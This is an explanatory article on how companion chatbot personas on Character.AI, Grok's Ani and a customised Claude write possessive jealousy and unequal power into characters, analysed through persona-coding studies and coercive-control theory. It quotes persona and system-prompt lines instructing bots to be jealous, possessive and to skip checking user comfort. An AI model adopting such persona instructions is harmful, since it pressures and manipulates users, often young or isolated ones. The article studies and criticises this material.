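# Unhealthy Attachment and Power Imbalance in Companion Chatbot Personas

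## What a companion persona is and how its text reaches the model

A companion chatbot is one that people use mainly for social, romantic or role-play conversation rather than for tasks. It runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict how a piece of writing will continue. The same model can play a therapist, a dragon or a jealous husband, depending on the persona text, which includes the name, self-description, opening line and anything else someone has written to define the character.

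On some services, each user shapes a companion for private use. Replika, for example, gives every user a single bot to customise. On Character.AI, creators publish their characters and other users, mostly strangers, chat with them. Lee and Joseph (2026), in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*, describe the site as part social media and part chatbot service, where people interact with each other almost entirely through the bots they make. They also compare it to fan fiction, except that a creator sets up the story and somebody else then writes it with the model.

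The audience is large and young. Lee and Joseph cite figures of over 20 million monthly users in October 2024, most of them 24 or younger, with the average user spending more than an hour a day on the site. (In November 2025 the company barred minors from open-ended chat.)

Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded Character.AI in 2021. They returned to Google in 2024 and about 30 employees followed, according to *Character.AI*, an investor's profile of the company by Contrary Research. In 2026 the company settled several lawsuits accusing it of pushing teenagers to self-harm and suicide, Harrison Dupré reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026). It filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to the Character.AI team's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). On 2 December it announced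 in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a vehicle of the investment firm Octave Advisors, had won the platform with a bid of more than $32 million. Attorneys general from 42 states have objected to the sale on privacy grounds. If the court approves it at the hearing on 7 and 8 December, adult users will keep their accounts, characters and chat histories under the new owner.

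### The form a creator fills in

To make a character, a creator types into a form. Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, collected the largest set of Character.AI personas to date, and they list the form's five text fields:

| Field | Limit in characters | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Name (required) | 20 | The name in the chat and in public listings |
| Tagline | 50 | A short line that helps users find the character |
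| Description | 500 | A few sentences of detail, up to a paragraph |
| Greeting (required) | 4,096 | The character's first message in a new chat |
| Definition | 32,000 | Backstory and instructions on how the bot behaves and replies |

Users see the greeting as soon as a chat opens. They may never see the definition, because a checkbox lets the creator keep it private. Another checkbox makes the model write a variation on the greeting for each new chat, so users may not see the creator's exact words. The remaining settings cover a picture, a voice, up to five tags and the character's visibility, which is public unless the creator changes it. In the company's sample text for the greeting box, a neighbour has knocked to say that his power is out, and he won't leave.

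Most creators leave most of the form blank. In the sample that Lee and Joseph gathered between July 2024 and January 2025, 33% of bots had a long description (the 500-character field) and only 4% had a definition. The 4% may be an undercount, since a crawler that visits public pages would probably miss private definitions. Even so, the usual character on the site has only a name, a greeting, and perhaps a tagline, and the greeting often contains most of the persona. Both the model and the user see the greeting, which is part of why Lee and Joseph based their whole analysis on greetings.

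An invented example, with an adult character and an adult user, gives an idea of how little text it takes:

- Name: Adrian Vale
- Tagline: Your boss.
- Description: CEO, 31. Cold to everyone but you. Jealous, protective.
- Greeting: *You are his new assistant, and he pays your rent.* You're late. Who were you with?

The words in italics, which a creator types between asterisks, are narration, and the rest is speech. Adrian's text is 159 characters long, out of the roughly 36,700 the form allows, and he has no definition. His text addresses the user as "you". Other creators write the placeholder {{user}}, which the software replaces with each user's name.

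### What counts as attachment, power and violence

Kieserman and colleagues read 2,468 published personas and coded each one for the kind of relationship it sets up. Three of their codes matter for a character like Adrian.

Unhealthy attachment, in Kieserman and colleagues' codebook, is controlling or coercive behaviour in the persona text, often within an intimate relationship and often towards the user. In practice, the adjectives jealous, obsessive, overprotective, overbearing, possessive, controlling and manipulative signal it. The category is wide. Among the codebook's examples, a character who is just "extremely and very possessive" gets the same label as one who "never lets you leave the apartment", though the first describes a temperament that the creator may not develop further and the second describes confinement.

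Power imbalance means that the character and the user have unequal power. Often the power is financial (he is a CEO and "loaded with money"), social (the user is his personal maid) or physical (he has razed the user's village). The code applies even if nobody misuses the power, so it covers a lot of ordinary storytelling. For example, Storychat, a rival service, teaches creators using an airship captain who is assessing the user as a new member of her crew. She isn't sinister, but the code would fit because she outranks the user. Kieserman and colleagues found power harder to code than attachment, which can be identified by certain adjectives.

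Violence or abuse is a separate code that applies when the text describes the character or the user as violent or abusive. It covers acts such as shouting, humiliation, slapping and shooting, general traits such as "ruthless" or "sadistic", and jobs that imply harm, such as serial killer. The target need not be the user, so a character who would kill *for* the user counts, as does a soldier who is brutal in general. A persona can therefore include violence, attachment such as possessiveness, or both, and many have both.

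Adrian would get the first two codes. "Jealous" is on the list of adjectives, and he shows jealousy when he asks, "Who were you with?" He has social power as the user's employer and financial power because he pays the rent, but he has done nothing violent.

The word "attachment" can be confusing here because it has other uses in discussions of chatbots and relationships. Adrian's jealousy is a line in a text box, whereas emotional dependence is a user's own reliance on a chatbot, to the point that stopping is hard or the chats displace other parts of life. Either can occur without the other. Someone can come to depend on a gentle bot that never makes a demand, and someone else can spend ten minutes with Adrian and forget him. Psychologists use "anxious attachment" for a pattern in how a person relates to people close to them, marked by fear of abandonment and a strong need for reassurance.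 A person with that pattern may feel jealous without controlling anybody. A user's choice of Adrian doesn't reveal which attachment pattern, if any, that user has.

The codebook's phrase "controlling or coercive" also calls to mind coercive control, a term from research on domestic abuse. Its best-known theorist is Evan Stark, whom Kieserman and colleagues do not cite. In *Coercive Control*, Stark (2009; first published in 2007) argued that domestic violence is a pattern of controlling behaviour that need not be violent. He defined coercion, as quoted in *Economic deprivation and intimate partner violence in Germany*, as "the use of force or threats to compel or dispel a particular response", and control as "structural forms of deprivation, exploitation, and command that compel obedience indirectly". When the two are combined, the victim lives in what Stark called a "condition of unfreedom".

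*Understanding Intimate Partner Violence*, an article that builds on Stark's account, divides the tactics along the same line. It lists violence and intimidation under coercion, and isolation, deprivation, exploitation and microregulation (rules for the small details of someone's day) under control. Coercion makes the victim comply immediately, while control wears away the means of living independently until the victim needs the abuser. Stark's theory is also gender-specific. Elezaj (2021), in slides that summarise a review of Stark's book, reports that the abusers are "almost exclusively males" and that Stark emphasises what men prevent women from doing for themselves. The persona codebook has no such restriction and would mark a possessive girlfriend the same way as a possessive boyfriend.

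By Stark's standard, a persona is weak evidence of coercive control. Coercive control is a course of conduct that an abuser develops by trial and error against a partner he knows intimately, whereas a creator writes a persona once, for people the creator has never met. If a man who pays a woman's rent asks her "Who were you with?" every evening, he is monitoring someone who depends on him financially, which is much closer to what Stark had in mind than the question asked once. Adrian's text contains the elements of coercive control, but as part of a story. The chatbot's user doesn't depend on Adrian for rent and can close the app, so a count of such personas is a count of depictions of coercive control.

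### From persona text to a reply

Each time the user sends a message, the service combines the persona and the conversation so far into one long text. The model predicts how that text continues, and the service shows the prediction as Adrian's reply. Because the model keeps no memory of Adrian between messages, the service repeats this process for the next message, with the last reply now included in the text.

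*Prompt Poet*, a tool that Character.AI released in 2024 for building such texts, includes a sample that illustrates the order. The character's name, title and description come first, followed by the definition, line by line, as though a narrator were speaking it. Next comes whatever the user has written about themselves, then any pinned messages, then the chat. The text ends with the character's name and a colon. The most likely continuation after "Adrian Vale:" is something Adrian would say, and the model generates it. The sample is from 2024, and the live product may well arrange these parts differently.

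The word "jealous" is therefore one more piece of text the model uses to predict its reply, and it makes a jealous line somewhat more likely and a breezy one somewhat less likely. The greeting serves as an example, so if Adrian's first message is short, cold and suspicious, a similar second message is a natural continuation.

Storychat warns creators that the model copies the first message more strongly than any other field, including its tense and length. JanitorAI, another rival service, says in its help page *The Basics* that most models will try to follow the speech and actions in the opening message. The documentation for SillyTavern, an open-source role-play program, gives much the same advice. Storychat also dismisses lists of adjectives such as "kind, mysterious, loyal", arguing in its guide that they give the model nothing to act on. It tells creators to write behaviour with a trigger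 instead, such as a character protecting his crewmates first when they are in danger.

This is craft knowledge, offered without test results. If it is right, counts of unhealthy personas may be unreliable, because coders recognise unhealthy attachment largely by its adjectives, while a question like "Who were you with?", which contains none of them, may influence the model more. A persona with three adjectives like "possessive" and a bland greeting might produce a milder bot than one that never uses such words.

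A model can also take in only a limited amount of text at once. This limit is called the context window and is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When a chat outgrows the window, the service has to cut some of the text. Storychat, which puts the window at roughly 8,000 to 9,000 tokens, reloads the description with every message and drops the oldest part of the chat. Chai's *Prompt Guiding Explained*, an undated guide for developers on another companion app, describes the same priorities for a default window of only 512 tokens. The app always keeps the persona, which may fill no more than half the window, and removes the creator's example dialogue as the real conversation grows.

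A long persona can make a bot lose track of the chat sooner, so JanitorAI recommends keeping permanent text under 2,500 tokens. A Character.AI definition that used all 32,000 characters would be roughly 7,000 tokens by Storychat's rule of thumb (1,000 tokens to about 750 words). That would fill most of a window the size of Storychat's before the chat began, though Character.AI's own window may be much larger.

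Adrian's jealousy is in his description, which these services keep when they cut older text. The detail that he pays the rent is only in the greeting, which Storychat adds once, at the start of the chat, and doesn't keep permanently. If Character.AI trims the same way, a long enough conversation would lose the rent but keep the jealousy, unless Adrian or the user had mentioned the rent again since. Adrian's replies also stay in the text for a while, so the model continues from each jealous answer and whatever the user wrote back.

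Some services don't pass every field to the model. JanitorAI's character bio and both of Storychat's bio fields are only for human readers, so if a creator calls a character possessive there, the model never receives the word. To test Character.AI, Kieserman and colleagues made 40 copies of one character and put the statement "I'm 21 years old" in the tagline of ten, the description of ten, the greeting of ten and the definition of ten. When asked their age, 39 bots gave the right answer and one refused to answer. The researchers concluded that the platform feeds all four fields to the model, even the tagline, which creators might take for mere advertising. The model playing Adrian therefore receives the words "Your boss."

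They then made 50 more copies with conflicting ages, such as 21 in one field and 61 in another. In every combination, the age in the greeting conflicted with the age in the description, the definition or the tagline, or in two or three of these at once. In some combinations the bots seemed to give one field's age more often than another's, but there was no consistent ranking of the fields. The more contradictions there were, the more likely the bots were to give an age that appeared in none of the fields.

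The test is small, and it is easy for the bots because age is a plain fact and a direct question at the start of a chat is the simplest way to retrieve it. The 39 correct ages do not show whether "jealous" in a description still affects the fortieth message, which is much harder to establish. The test does show that a creator who describes a character as possessive in one field and easygoing in another cannot count on the bot to follow either description.

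The persona text competes with other influences on the model's reply. Character.AI's creator guide, *Character Book*, lists four influences: the attributes the creator wrote, training from users' star ratings, any persona the user has written for themselves, and the current conversation. The guide warns that a character built for a particular word game may still go along with a user who wants to talk about something else. Adrian's user could likewise influence his replies by writing a persona as the majority shareholder of his company, or by responding to "Who were you with?" by asking what he would like for lunch.

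## How possessive and controlling attachment is written into a persona

Creators mostly write possessiveness as a list of traits. One persona in the random sample that Kieserman and colleagues read describes a man as "extremely overprotective of those he loves and possessive, bordering on obsession". Another, from the popular sample, lists "Protective. Cocky. Blunt." and later "Clingy" and "Obsessive". Users had exchanged more than 38 million messages with that persona when the researchers collected it in 2025.

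The traits on these lists include feelings, such as "jealous," and ways of behaving, such as "manipulative." The word "manipulative" doesn't specify what the character does, so the model has to generate the manipulation itself.

The trait list matches coercive control least closely of all the devices in this section. Stark defined coercion and control by what an abuser does, whereas a trait like "jealous" describes a feeling that a person may not act on. At most, the trait gives the character a motive for coercive or controlling tactics.

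### From exceptions to locked doors

The popular persona above also contains the line "Can be harsh, but is much nicer to you." Adrian's "Cold to everyone but you" works the same way, as does a more extreme example in the codebook, "Violent to everyone but you." These lines give the user a difficult man's favor before the conversation starts. Every user gets the same special treatment, because "you" refers to whoever opens the chat.

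Adrian's gentleness toward the user is closest to intimidation, because when a man is brutal to everyone else, his gentleness is also a reminder of what he could do. It is also somewhat isolating, since a partner who is rude to all your friends will soon drive some of them away. But both effects need other people, and a chat with Adrian usually has none. Unless the user or the model introduces another character, such as a sister or a waiter, the user sees only his gentle side.

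Confinement is easier to recognise. The codebook phrase "Never lets you leave the apartment" plainly describes isolation. A real abuser enforces it with a lock, or with fear of what will happen if his partner goes out, but the persona has only that sentence. If the user types that she climbs out of the kitchen window, her message becomes part of the text and the model has to continue from there. It may write that he catches her by the ankle, but she can then write that he misses.

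Captivity can also come from the plot. One popular greeting reads "You had been captured by the task force". Kieserman and colleagues cite it as an example of a high-stakes situation, their separate code for danger and lack of agency. The user is no freer than in the apartment, but nothing in the line suggests that the captors are possessive.

Some creators present a character's violence as proof of love. The popular persona lists "Will kill for you" between being nicer to the user and being clingy. That line falls under the violence code, so a coder would want another cue, such as "Obsessive", before adding the attachment code. It also isn't quite coercion in Stark's sense, which requires force or threats that compel a response, because the character hasn't asked for anything. It would become a controlling tactic if it put people the user wanted to see at risk. For example, a user might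 avoid meeting an ex because the character might kill them. In the chat, though, the user decides whether the ex exists.

Questions can do similar work without a single possessive adjective. Kieserman and colleagues quote no persona that interrogates the user about their movements, so Adrian will have to serve. "Who were you with?" takes it for granted that the user was with somebody and that he is entitled to know. "You're late" assumes a timetable. Asked every evening, such questions would amount to monitoring and microregulation. But Adrian has no way of checking the answer. The user can say she was with the King of Norway, and the model will probably work him into the story. (If she answers truthfully, the fictional boss is no better informed, but the company that stores the chat is.)

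A persona's creator can write the victim's side as well as the abuser's. One popular greeting describes a man who yells at the user and slaps them, then excuses him: "Sure, he's just like this because of his short temper", followed by "You both love each other....right?" A real abuser has to work to make his partner think like this, but here the creator has written the rationalisation into the opening message as the user's own. The user can reject it in their first reply, but a user who plays along starts the story having already forgiven him.

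Leaving is easy as well. Alex Cardinell, whose company Nomi AI lets people design romantic chatbots, told The New York Times for *Elon Musk gambles on sexualised AI companions*, "You can withdraw consent extremely safely by just closing the app". He has a product to sell, but he is right about the character, because nothing in a persona can follow the user out of the app. Whether the user wants to leave and what the app does to bring them back are separate questions.

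### What the word "yandere" brings with it

A creator can invoke most of these devices with the single word "yandere", as in the codebook's example "Yandere. Extremely and very possessive." The term comes from Japanese popular fiction and combines *yanderu* (to be mentally or emotionally ill) with *deredere* (lovey-dovey). A yandere is affectionate to the point of obsession and will go to extreme lengths to be with the person she loves.

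Fans trace the yandere character type back at least to a character in the manga *JoJo's Bizarre Adventure* in 1992. Characters from the 2005 game *School Days* and the 2006 manga *Future Diary* helped popularize it. In *Yandere Simulator*, a game whose developer has been releasing test versions since 2014, the player is a schoolgirl who gets rid of, violently or otherwise, anyone she thinks is attracting the boy she loves. Most yandere in this fiction are female.

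Language models' training text very likely includes plot summaries, fan discussions and fan fiction in which "yandere" appears alongside rivals who disappear and declarations of love that sound like threats. Putting the word in a persona makes the model more likely to write similar things, even if the creator hasn't described them. "Jealous" should have a less specific effect, because people also use it to describe toddlers and colleagues.

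It follows from how these models work that persona text affects their behaviour. How strong the effect is, and whether it lasts through a long chat, has to be tested, and Kieserman and colleagues list the influence of persona text on behaviour as an open question. The effect could also go further than the creator intended, so that someone who wanted a clingy sweetheart ends up with a murderous character.

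The name of a famous character could have the same effect. Many Character.AI personas come from existing fiction, and some consist of little more than the name. A bot called Yuno Gasai, after the heroine of *Future Diary* who helped popularise the type, might act possessively even if the rest of its form were blank. The codebook covers behaviour described in the persona text, so a coder following it strictly would mark nothing.

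### Which of Adrian's lines would count

Most of Adrian's text would not earn him the unhealthy attachment code. A coder following the published codebook would probably read it like this:

| Adrian's text | Unhealthy attachment? |
|---|---|
| Your boss. | No. It sets up power. |
| Cold to everyone but you. | Unlikely on its own |
| Jealous | Yes. The word is on the codebook's list. |
| protective | Not on its own |
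| *You are his new assistant, and he pays your rent.* | No. It sets up power. |
| You're late. | Unlikely. Any boss might say it. |
| Who were you with? | Probably, next to "jealous"; otherwise arguable |

The label depends mostly on the word "Jealous". Without it, the best remaining evidence would be the question, and careful coders could disagree about whether Adrian is being possessive or just wants to know which client kept his assistant.

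Attachment was easier to code than power because coders would rarely disagree about the word "jealous". To code power, they often have to interpret the situation themselves. When a character is the user's bodyguard, for instance, he is physically stronger but the user is presumably paying him, and the researchers found it unclear who had more power.

The paper reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 across all its codes but gives no separate figure for attachment. Kappa measures how much two coders agree beyond chance. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the chance agreement. If two coders would agree on 70% of personas by chance, a kappa of 0.82 means they agreed on about 95%.

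High agreement shows that the coders noticed the same things, not that the personas they marked are the most controlling ones.

"Protective" is the hardest of the borderline words to classify. The codebook lists "overprotective" but not "protective". In its examples of unhealthy attachment, "protective" appears alongside other terms, as with Yves, who is "fiercely protective and possessive of his girlfriend". It seems right not to count "protective" on its own, since nobody would call Storychat's character coercive for protecting his crewmates from danger.

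A man who steps between the user and a gunman is protective, but a man who decides that the user's friends are a bad influence also considers himself protective. The important difference is who decides what counts as danger. The single word "protective" doesn't specify this, so the model can write either character. Adding "jealous", as Adrian's description does, makes the second more likely.

Crime stories make it even harder for a coder to tell protection from control. One popular persona is a yakuza boss whose spouse nobody in the underworld dares to touch, and who knows that his own position puts the user "in constant danger". Because this danger is real within the story and comes from him, he will always have a reason to keep the user indoors.

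Descriptions of physical closeness can also be ambiguous. "Has to be touching you in some way" could describe a cuddly boyfriend or one who can't bear the user to leave the room. Kieserman and colleagues read it charitably, as an example of an intimate relationship.

### Ani, a possessive companion from xAI

Companies as well as hobbyists write these characters. On 14 July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, added animated companions to its chatbot Grok. The best known is Ani, a 22-year-old with blonde pigtails and a goth wardrobe. Her persona is in a system prompt, the instructions that an operator puts before the conversation and that users don't normally see.

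Casey Newton of the newsletter *Platformer* quoted two lines of it that week, and 9to5Mac's *Grok may be breaking App Store rules with sexualized AI chatbots* reprinted them. One makes Ani the user's "CRAZY IN LOVE girlfriend" in a "codepedent" relationship. The other is "You have an extremely jealous personality, you are possessive of the user." At the time, Apple's App Store listed Grok as suitable for ages 12 and up.

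404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's website was leaking the prompts for Ani and several other characters. *xAI Ani System Prompt*, an undated post on a personal blog, contains what looks like the full text of Ani's prompt. It isn't an official release, but it contains both of Newton's lines, including the misspelling of "codependent", so it is probably genuine or close to it.

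Most of Ani's persona is harmless. She grew up in a tiny town with a small dog named Dominus, likes indie music, and gives cute things absurdly grand names. Only a few lines are possessive, but they are blunter than anything in the hobbyists' examples above. She expects the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION". She is "EXTREMELY JEALOUS", and one line reads, "If you feel jealous you shout expletives!!!" Kieserman and colleagues' coders would have classified her easily, and might have added the violence code, which covers hostile yelling.

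The line about expletives also follows Storychat's recommendation to pair a behaviour with a trigger. Another instruction, "Do not say your feelings out loud, just act on them", should produce a character who behaves jealously without ever using the word. xAI also told Ani to avoid asking whether users are comfortable with a topic, on the grounds that asking feels unnatural. In a possessive and sexually explicit character, this removes one of the few times the user might have been invited to object.

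The prompt also contradicts itself. In one place Ani chats as if she and the user have just met, and in another they are already a committed couple. When someone is rude, she should be "cold and distant" according to one section and shout expletives according to another. Kieserman and colleagues' bots became erratic when their fields gave conflicting ages, and Ani's temper may be erratic because her instructions conflict too.

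Of the behaviours that make up coercive control, her prompt includes only demands. It doesn't have her lock the user in, check on their movements or turn them against their friends. Unlike Adrian, though, she comes with an app that rewards the user for giving her attention. Common Sense Media (2026), an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, tested Grok using accounts for 13- to 17-year-olds. Its assessment, *Grok and @grok on X*, describes relationship levels that rise as the user spends time with a companion and does things the companion "likes", and daily streaks that unlock clothing. Cardinell's remark about closing the app still holds, but the app also sends push notifications inviting users back, sometimes into a sexual scene.

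It isn't clear what happened to the jealous lines in Ani's prompt. Common Sense Media's assessment, last updated on 22 January 2026, still lists Ani as a companion for adults, but its testers saw possessiveness in Grok's companions generally and don't attribute it to her specifically. An undated fan-style profile, Tech Dev Notes' *Ani*, describes her as "Subtly Overly Possessive" and says that she "secretly desires" the codependent relationship. This wording could mean that xAI toned the prompt down, though the same profile also calls her extremely jealous and possessive and doesn't mention any change by the company.

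### A possessive Claude

A user can also end up with a possessive partner on a service that doesn't offer one. For *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here's what they said about their partners*, in BBC Science Focus, Amelia Tait (2026) sent written questions to "Teddy", a customised version of Anthropic's general-purpose assistant Claude. Teddy's self-description began "I'm possessive, protective, devoted", then added playful, confident and teasing.

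The user is a 44-year-old woman in Massachusetts whom Tait calls Vera. Her husband works a lot, and her friends and family live in another country. She first used AI for small jobs, such as working out the calories in her dogs' food. "I didn't go in to set up an AI companion," she told Tait, "it just kind of happened." She and Teddy declared their love in November 2025. In May 2026, she pasted in Tait's questions and let the chatbot answer at length.

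The word "possessive" would be enough to give Teddy's trait list the unhealthy attachment code, but the list is very thin evidence of control. Teddy's answers about Vera are admiring, calling her brave and describing her becoming "softer with herself". A model's description of its own character is also just more generated text, and Teddy may never have objected to anything Vera did, even though it called itself possessive.

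It is also unclear who chose the word "possessive". Vera may have written it into Teddy's instructions, or the model may have produced it in an early conversation and she liked it enough to let it stay. Ryan Boyd, a computational social scientist whom Tait interviewed, argues that chatbots reflect back the information people give them. That would make Vera the likelier source, though she might have led the model to the word without typing it herself.

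Anthropic doesn't present Claude as a companion. In October 2026 its president, Daniela Amodei, said that "Claude can never be your manager or your therapist or your partner" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei warns against AI girlfriends and boyfriends*). By then Vera had been in love with Teddy, a Claude persona, for almost a year. Teddy has no public page, greeting or interaction count, so a study of published personas would miss him.

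## How unequal financial, social and physical power is written into a persona

To give a character power over the user, a creator has to supply a reason the user can't just ignore him. Kieserman and colleagues' codebook lists financial, social and physical power, and many popular characters have more than one. "CEO Jungkook and you're his assistant", a persona based on a K-pop singer, is rich and famous and employs the user. Users had exchanged 25 million messages with him when the researchers collected the persona in 2025.

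It still helps to consider financial, social and physical power separately, because each ties the user to the character in a different way. For example, an assistant depends on her employer for her salary, while a prisoner cannot leave until somebody unlocks the door.

### Money

"Billionaire CEO" was one of the ten most used characters in Lee and Joseph's data, with 215 million chats. His greeting begins with the user walking along a busy pavement without looking where they are going, and presumably bumping into him.

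Adrian's wealth gives him power over the user because he spends it on the user's rent. A rich persona, such as the codebook's CEO who is "loaded with money", has little power over a user who isn't short of money. A user who plays a shipping heiress, for example, has no reason to be impressed.

Debt creates a stronger tie than employment, because a debtor can't resign and still owes the money after moving to another city. In one popular greeting that Kieserman and colleagues quote, the user owes the mafia a significant sum. It begins "One harrowing day, you found yourself in the clutches of the mafia". Such creditors would probably use threats or violence to collect the debt.

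The Chinese social app Soul has an AI boyfriend with a "bossy CEO" persona. *Fast-Food Intimacy* (2026), a study of Chinese women who used it, describes the persona as powerful and possessive but also paternalistic and protective. Participants found it dismissive and controlling. When one of them confided in the AI boyfriend at a vulnerable moment, it suggested that she buy a virtual "teddy bear ice cream". The character's wealth is fictional, so she would have had to pay for it herself.

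### Rank

Social power depends on how far apart the user and the character are in rank and on how closely the creator ties them together. The codebook's example "you're his personal maid" puts the user in the character's service and probably in his home. Another of the study's examples, a persona with only 21 messages, starts "Your a tourist in Romania" and gives the tourist "a small liking to the prince". The prince ranks far above the tourist, but he doesn't employ the tourist, who can go home.

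School bullies hold no formal position. "Alice the Bully" had 259 million chats, more than the Billionaire CEO. In her greeting, she calls the user a dweeb and bumps into them on purpose. Her power is the social standing that lets her do this in a corridor without consequences. In another popular persona, one of the top bullies at the user's high school learns that the two of them are partners for a class project and remarks that the user looks weak. Most people would deal with a bully by keeping away, so the creator uses the project to force the two together.

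### Force

A character with physical power doesn't need to offer the user anything. In the persona behind the codebook's razed village example, Sukuna, a villain from the manga *Jujutsu Kaisen*, destroyed the village months before the chat begins. He doesn't need to threaten the user again, because the home they might have run to is gone, and the neighbours probably are too. The creator uses half a sentence to establish a degree of isolation that would take a real abuser a long time to impose on a partner.

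Another Sukuna chatbot, the second most used character in Lee and Joseph's data, opens with only "Bow down before me, you fool." Its creator can leave out the village because fans already know what Sukuna does to people.

Captor personas have a more organised kind of physical power. In a popular persona set in the video game *Call of Duty*, a task force holds the user captive and has decided to torture them until they confess. Other personas present captivity as charming. Miller (2025) describes Officer Furina, a mischievous Character.AI warden who enjoys "finding interesting prisoners in her silver and gold prison". Her tone is much lighter, but she also controls whether her prisoners can leave.

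### How a greeting casts the user

Nearly all these examples use the word "you", and much of the power imbalance comes from the role this assigns the user. A line such as "He is a demanding CEO" leaves the user free to play his rival or his mother, while "You are his new assistant" makes the user his subordinate.

In the mafia greeting, the creator sets up unequal power before the user has typed a word. The greeting makes the user a debtor who needs money or mercy and has no obvious way out ("in the clutches"). It describes the loan in the past tense, so the user has to reply as somebody who borrowed money, despite never agreeing to. The model will most likely treat the debt as a fact too.

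Some creators also write the user's first response. In the Jungkook greeting, the user tries to tell him that there is too much work, and he tuts and asks, "Good girls don't talk back, do they?" The user has objected and been overruled before she types anything. She can object again, but the story already contains an example of how he responds.

Lee and Joseph compared the words that follow "you are" in greetings with the words used to describe everyone else. Typical labels for the user include "a new student", "alone" and "pregnant", while the other people are more often a "bully", "rude" or "cold". The user's labels don't mention power, but each suggests a reason to need someone. For example, a new student doesn't know anybody, and a person who is alone has no one else to ask.

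Character.AI's own sample greeting, with the neighbour who won't leave, is a short example of the technique. It places the user at home with a man at the door and doesn't explain why he stays. A creator can also leave the user's role undefined. One persona with over 38 million messages includes the instruction "make up the situation, roleplay however you want".

### Dependence by plot

A character with no money or title can still have power over a user who is bleeding. The openings under Kieserman and colleagues' high-stakes code include capture, injury, intoxication and forced closeness. These openings often make one person dependent on the other, though it isn't always the user:

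| Opening | Who depends on whom |
|---|---|
| A task force has captured the user | The user depends on the captors for safety and release |
| The user is "completely at his mercy" in bloodstained snow | The user depends on the character, at least until help arrives |
| An enemy has shot the character | The character depends on the user, if the user stays to help |
| It is late at night and the character is drunk | Unclear. He may need looking after, or he may be dangerous |
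| The two must share a room that has one bed | Neither. They are equally stuck |

The drunk character is the most ambiguous, because the user could be putting him to bed with a glass of water or could be alone with a large man who has stopped listening. If the user is drunk instead, it is also unclear whether they can consent to any romance that follows, which may be why the researchers made intoxication part of the code.

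Lacking information can also make a user dependent on a character. Levi Ackerman, a soldier from the anime *Attack on Titan* and the third most used character in Lee and Joseph's data, has a greeting in which the user wakes up in a strange bed in a soldier's room. The user would naturally start by asking Levi where they are.

Most of these situations are temporary. The wound heals, the drunk man sobers up and another hotel room becomes available, unless the user or the model prolongs the emergency. A job or a debt lasts longer, because the user will need money again next month even if nothing else happens in the story. An opening in the snow is more intense than one about Adrian's rent, but the rent may therefore be the better foundation for a story about control.

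### Settings with a hierarchy built in

A creator who sets a story in the mafia doesn't have to explain the chain of command. Users already associate the mafia with bosses, debts, enemies and the idea that members can't leave, much as they associate "yandere" with a style of love. They can tell from the title of "Mafia Boss Fling", which has almost 134 million messages, that the boss gives the orders.

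Most users know the hierarchy of a school from experience. Teachers have authority over pupils, popular pupils have standing that new ones lack, and everyone has to return the next day. This kind of hierarchy can be harmless. One popular school persona, based on the manga *My Hero Academia*, advertises heroic teachers, gourmet lunches and advanced security. The teachers outrank the user, but nothing in the published lines suggests that this is a problem.

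In arranged marriages, the pressure comes instead from people outside the couple. Lee and Joseph found several clusters of greetings about these marriages. The husband is often a mafia boss or a prince, and one partner is often much happier about the match than the other. The user can't get out by persuading the husband, since he may not have chosen the marriage either.

### Hard cases

Arranged marriages also make it hard to judge who has power. Kieserman and colleagues' example of explicitly equal power is a persona that casts the user as a rich man's daughter who was "destined to marry a wealthy man". "Equal" fairly describes the two families, but it is less clear that it describes the couple. The groom is wealthy, whereas the bride's father may not share his wealth with her, and "destined" suggests that she did not choose the marriage. If the groom is equally unable to refuse, the user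 faces coercion from her family without any power imbalance between her and the chatbot's character.

A wealthy character can also depend financially on the user. In *I spent a week dating AI boyfriends*, Coffey describes a husband called Kai who will inherit his father's business empire only if he enters an arranged marriage with the user, which he resents. Kai would presumably lose the inheritance if the user left, so a coder who considered only the business empire would wrongly record him as the one with financial power.

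The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reviewed dozens of companion and role-play platforms and found a stranger example, a "government-assigned girlfriend". The government has power over both people in this story. Whether either has power over the other depends on what the government does to couples who refuse, which the label doesn't specify.

A bodyguard is physically stronger than the user, but his salary gives his employer power over him. His job title doesn't show who that employer is, so it helps to ask who can end the arrangement. If the user hired him and can dismiss him, she controls how his strength is used. If her father hired him with orders to keep her indoors, he is confining her, even if he is polite about it.

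Some powerful characters are kind. Laufer's *AI love you* (2025), a master's thesis at Charles University in Prague, reports that searches of Character.AI turned up a few rich or popular boyfriends who pamper the user and give her "princess treatment", and many more who are cold and possessive. A husband who pays for everything and asks for nothing has financial power, so the power code applies. But he isn't controlling the user in Stark's sense, because he doesn't deprive her of anything or give her orders.

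A husband can have more power than his wife without being controlling. Parents, surgeons and ships' captains all have power over people who depend on them, and calling them all controlling would make it harder to identify the ones who are. Unequal power still deserves attention even when nobody abuses it, because a generous husband could stop being generous. If the user has no income, her comfort depends on his mood, and she may start to watch it. This is a reasonable worry about a real marriage, where people do change.

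### What Adrian's power adds to his jealousy

If Adrian were only a jealous neighbour who asked, "Who were you with?", the user could tell him to mind his own business and lose little or nothing. If he were her boss and paid her rent but wasn't jealous, "You're late" would be an ordinary complaint from an employer, although a human resources department would object to the arrangement.

When he is jealous and also has power over her, she has a reason to answer. His jealousy leads him to demand an answer, and if she tells him to mind his own business, he could take away her job and her flat. He doesn't have to mention either of them for her to think of it. Stark's definition of control includes structures that "compel obedience indirectly", and this is a small fictional example. A coder who looked at either trait alone would miss it.

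The creator hasn't written a threat, so whether Adrian ever makes one depends on the model's output. Coffey met a character who did something similar. Isaac Hernandez, a husband who had grown cold since the wedding, ordered her out of the car during an argument and told her to walk home. She replied that she would take the car and he could walk. He gripped her arm and used his money as a reason she couldn't refuse, answering, "I paid for this car, it's mine."

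Coffey told the chatbot Isaac that she was pregnant, that she had evidence of his violence and that he would never meet the baby unless he behaved. Isaac grudgingly agreed to drive them home and make dinner, but the effect lasted only about one message. Neither the baby nor the evidence was in his persona. Coffey had invented both on the spot, and the model accepted them.

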